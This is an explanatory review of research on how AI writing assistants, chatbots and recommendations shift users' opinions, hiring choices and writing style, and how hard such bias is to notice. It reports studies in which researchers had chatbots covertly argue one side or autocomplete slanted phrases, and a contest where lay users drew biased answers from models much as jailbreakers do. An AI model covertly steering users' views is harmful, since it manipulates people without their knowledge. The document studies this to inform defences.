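Ordinary users can find biases when they try. In Penn State's Bias-a-Thon contest, 52 people submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from eight AI models. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* reports that 53 of the prompts produced similar answers when researchers tried them on several language models. Entrants used plain language rather than the computed strings of characters that specialists sometimes use to get past a model's safeguards. The biases they found fell into eight categories, including a bias in favour of Western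 nations in accounts of history. The winning entry showed that models rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne.

This is good evidence that finding bias doesn't take technical skill. It is weaker evidence about whether users notice bias in everyday use, because the entrants had volunteered to look for it and submitted only their successes. Some entrants asked about niche subjects they knew well, where they could recognise a slanted answer. Most people ask chatbots about things they don't know, which helps to explain why they miss the bias.

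### Opinions planted in writing suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

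Several of the same researchers then ran a larger test, with 2,582 people across two experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. As one group typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A second group wrote without help, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

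On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so writing alongside the model seems to matter. About 30% of the people with suggestions accepted none, and their attitudes shifted too, but that comparison is weaker than the main one because they aren't a random group.

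In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. Attitudes again moved towards the model's side, but not in the control group.

Few participants noticed the slant in the suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A reader could easily take that for background information, although it states one side of a legal dispute as settled.

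Williams-Ceci and colleagues can't say why people's attitudes changed. People may have adjusted their stated opinion to match what they had just written, or worked out their opinion from their own essay. The model's arguments may also have been the easiest to recall. The survey came soon after the essay, so the experiments don't show how long the change lasts.

### Following a biased recommendation

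The stakes are higher for decisions than for opinions, because an employer who follows a biased model affects other people. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 Americans four minutes per job to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

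Participants chose once without help and three times with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had invented the recommendations. For the moderate bias, they either copied or reversed the rate at which three real language models preferred white candidates. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often people picked mostly white candidates |
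|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People matched the system's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its strong bias only a little. Their own leanings made no detectable difference. Their opinions of the recommendations mattered more, but even people who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates when the system strongly favoured non-white candidates.

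The design made the system's advice easy to follow, because the qualified candidates were about equally good and four minutes left little time to find a better reason for choosing between them. The experiment shows that a recommendation can settle a close choice, but not that people would hire a worse candidate because a model recommended one. Close choices are common in hiring, though, and a tie-breaker that consistently works against a group can exclude it as effectively as open preference can.

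The influence can also work against a stereotype. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes experiments in which people chose character traits for men and women after seeing AI recommendations. People's choices became more stereotyped when the recommendations fitted gender stereotypes, and the pattern reversed when the recommendations challenged them.

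### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments showed people biased material and tested them soon afterwards. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

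Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.49 points). The share of people who would support a payment of $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point with the covert chatbot, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

Much of the difference comes from how rarely the subject came up. The researchers had picked basic income because it fits into conversations about jobs and money, and after the first five weeks they added economic news and conversation starters to give the subject more chances to come up. Even so, the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

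We can estimate the effect on the people whom the argument did reach by dividing the average effect by the increase in the share of people reached, which was 51 percentage points:

effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The covert messages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect either. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

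On average, users with the covert chatbot rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than the control group did, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it. These differences are small (the open conversation raised the persuasion rating by 1.55 standard deviations), but they suggest that users notice a slant to some extent and that a company that planted one might lose customers.

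The results are more compatible with those of Williams-Ceci and colleagues than they look. Everybody in the autocomplete experiments had to write about the subject, and their shift of almost half a point is close to the effect of the open conversation, although the questions differed. Velez and colleagues also ran a test that falls in between. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can evidently change people's opinions when they discuss the subject with it.

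This result is hard to apply to default answers. Users will meet defaults far more often than planted arguments, because an argument about basic income fits only some conversations, while every question about meals, weddings or careers calls for some default. But a default is usually an assumption made in passing, and passing mentions had little effect in this experiment. The experiment also measured movement away from the user's own view. A default that agrees with the user would not cause such movement, but it may make the user more certain.

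### What unmodified models do to people's writing

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied writing suggestions from a model with no planted opinion. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had always lived in their country. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, now an old model. The instructions to the model included the topic but did not mention any country.

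In the logs, the first food the model suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure was almost always Western, and never the one the person finally wrote about.

The researchers then measured how alike the essays were, using the cosine similarity between vectors that represent whole texts. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays by writers from the same country also became more alike, but by less (0.26 standard deviations for Indians and 0.33 for Americans).

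Because higher similarity doesn't show which group's style changed, the researchers compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who had none. Suggestions brought Indian writers closer to the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans closer to the Indians' unaided style by 0.12. The researchers conclude that the model mainly pulls Indians towards Western writing.

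That conclusion fits the suggestions the model made, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The main significance test treats almost 7,000 pairs of essays as separate observations, although they come from only 118 people and each essay appears in dozens of pairs. Both directional effects are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

Another test used a program trained to guess whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. It was right for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely above the 55% it would have reached by guessing "Indian" every time. An email about leave doesn't mention festivals or film stars, so the suggestions must have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. But only 65 emails were written with suggestions,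 so the exact figure means little.

The suggestions had less effect on what people said they liked. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without. Among those with suggestions, 13.9% chose Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those without. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 44% with suggestions and 54% without, a gap that would often arise by chance in groups this small. Agarwal and colleagues say the sample is too small for firm conclusions about preferences.

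The effect is clearest in the wording. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could equally describe Christmas. Another praised biryani for its "rich flavors and spices", as a restaurant might describe it to foreigners. The researchers didn't ask the writers what they had noticed, but their behaviour suggests that generic phrases may be harder to notice than unwanted names. Writers typed past suggested celebrities they didn't want, but a phrase like "rich flavors" isn't wrong, so they had no error to correct.

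Indians accepted more of the suggestions than Americans (25% against 19%), and about half the text in their essays came from the model. They also had to edit suggestions slightly more often. Both groups wrote faster with help, but each accepted suggestion saved Indians less time.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified models on a much larger scale in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinion on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the person's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph to write another version, which the person could edit. Another 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

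With AI, the same writers seemed more educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English. The odds that readers would place a writer above any given level were 5.3 times higher for education and 4.4 times higher for income, and the odds that they would take the writer for a native speaker were 4.1 times higher. Writers also came across as more confident and somewhat more extreme in their opinions. All three models shifted perceptions in much the same direction, and the writers became harder to tell apart on 22 of the 29 measures.

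Readers' impressions thus moved towards the kind of person who writes much of the English web. The corpus may not be the cause, because clear and correct prose sounds educated whoever wrote it. Röttger and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the shift, because raters may prefer text that sounds informed and confident.

The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly with minor changes, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. More than half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own version did. Yet the same people said they wouldn't want AI to change how extreme they seemed or what background they appeared to have.

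Later experiments also found effects on readers. In a game with real money, readers entrusted 1.56 pence more out of 20 to writers who had used AI than to those who hadn't. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more than unassisted ones on a 100-point scale. Both effects were largest where AI had most changed how the writer came across. Some AI-assisted writing will end up on the web, where later models can learn from it.

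### Why a default is hard to see

Good writing is part of the problem. Readers in that study rated the AI paragraphs as clearer and much more informative than the writers' own, and people may assume that somebody has checked the contents of clear, informative prose. A model's answer also lacks a source showing whose experience it describes.

A chatbot also usually gives only one answer, which leaves users nothing to compare it with. A web search for breakfast customs returns a list of named pages, whose claims may conflict. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared the variety of claims in language models' responses and in search results. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as democracy, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. Another model broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program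 grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers did the same with the top 40 Google results for each topic.

They used a measure of diversity from ecology:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of claims in one group, and the sum runs over all groups. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim accounts for 85% of the total and the other three for 5% each, D is about 1.8, so the model is slightly less varied than one that makes two claims equally often.

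The web pages found by search averaged 3,110 on this measure of diversity, 18.7% more than the 2,621 averaged by GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers couldn't sample the web pages as completely as the models' answers. But the gap is closing, since newer models were more diverse than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. This counts against the common claim that chatbots are becoming more uniform. Models also gave more varied answers when software looked up web pages and added them to the prompt, as many chatbots now do. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

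These figures show what is available to a user who rephrases the question or keeps reading. One person usually sees less, because hardly anyone reads 200 answers or 40 web pages about K-pop. Some of the additional claims on the web may also be false, so more diversity doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy.

The researchers also compared the models' claims about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models reproduced significantly more of the variety in the English articles for five of the countries, and did not reproduce significantly more of the variety in the local-language articles for any. All the requests were in English, so an English-speaking reader would get these answers with no sign that local writers describe the topics differently.

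People also have little reason to question an answer they already agree with. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They switched to the system's answer 32.7% of the time when it disagreed with them, and changed their answer 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

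Americans will therefore be the least likely to question a default that suits them. People elsewhere have more reason to notice it, but they may also take the model's answer as evidence of what is normal outside their own country.

### Warnings, labels and other aids

Warnings are the simplest remedy, but they have worked poorly. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran an experiment on four political topics in which they told some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). Röttger and colleagues tried pop-up messages that named particular distortions, such as making the writer's opinions seem more extreme. With these messages, writers edited the AI text no more often and liked it just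 as much.

However, some evidence suggests that awareness can reduce AI's influence. Velez and colleagues cite work by Orchinik and Rand in which a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people against political persuasion by AI. They also cite DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that a model persuades people less when they perceive it as politically biased. The warnings may have failed because they didn't create that perception, or because people need a warning at the moment they read a slanted sentence. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the autocomplete study, has proposed testing warnings that appear alongside the suggestions.

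Information about training data can backfire by making a system look better than it is. Chen and Sundar, in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed people a system that reads emotions from faces, along with some of its labelled training pictures. For some participants, half the labels were wrong. According to Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, the 430 participants trusted the system more when the labels were accurate. When it read every white face correctly and every Black face wrongly, they trusted it less, but their wish to use it did not fall. Accurate labels don't make a sample representative. For example, every caption in a collection of breakfast pictures could be correct even if all the breakfasts were American.

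*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity among the training pictures or the people who labelled them led participants to expect fairer results and trust the system more. This extra trust is reasonable if the diversity improves the system, but a company could display the same signs without improving anything. Asking people to label some pictures themselves did not make them find the data more credible, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen publishes research exploring algorithmic bias and trust in artificial intelligence*.

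Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which some employers use in unconscious bias training, before choosing applicants. These participants tended to choose about 13% more applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so the 13% figure is tentative.

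Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help. This should at least give a person something to compare the answer with. But people in the face-judging experiment also gave their own answers first, and they still changed them in a third of the disagreements.

The obvious way to help users notice a default answer is to show other answers beside it, such as what people eat in two other countries. Much like the cue that worked for the face classifier, this would let users see that the system's results differ between groups. None of these experiments tested this approach.

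Developers can also change the model so that users have less to notice. Röttger and colleagues first added an instruction to preserve the writer's position, which didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. They then had the model write several versions and used a program trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's stance. That cut the exaggeration by 54.6%. But the chosen versions seemed less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI text to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that wants people to like its assistant would have little commercial reason to make the change.
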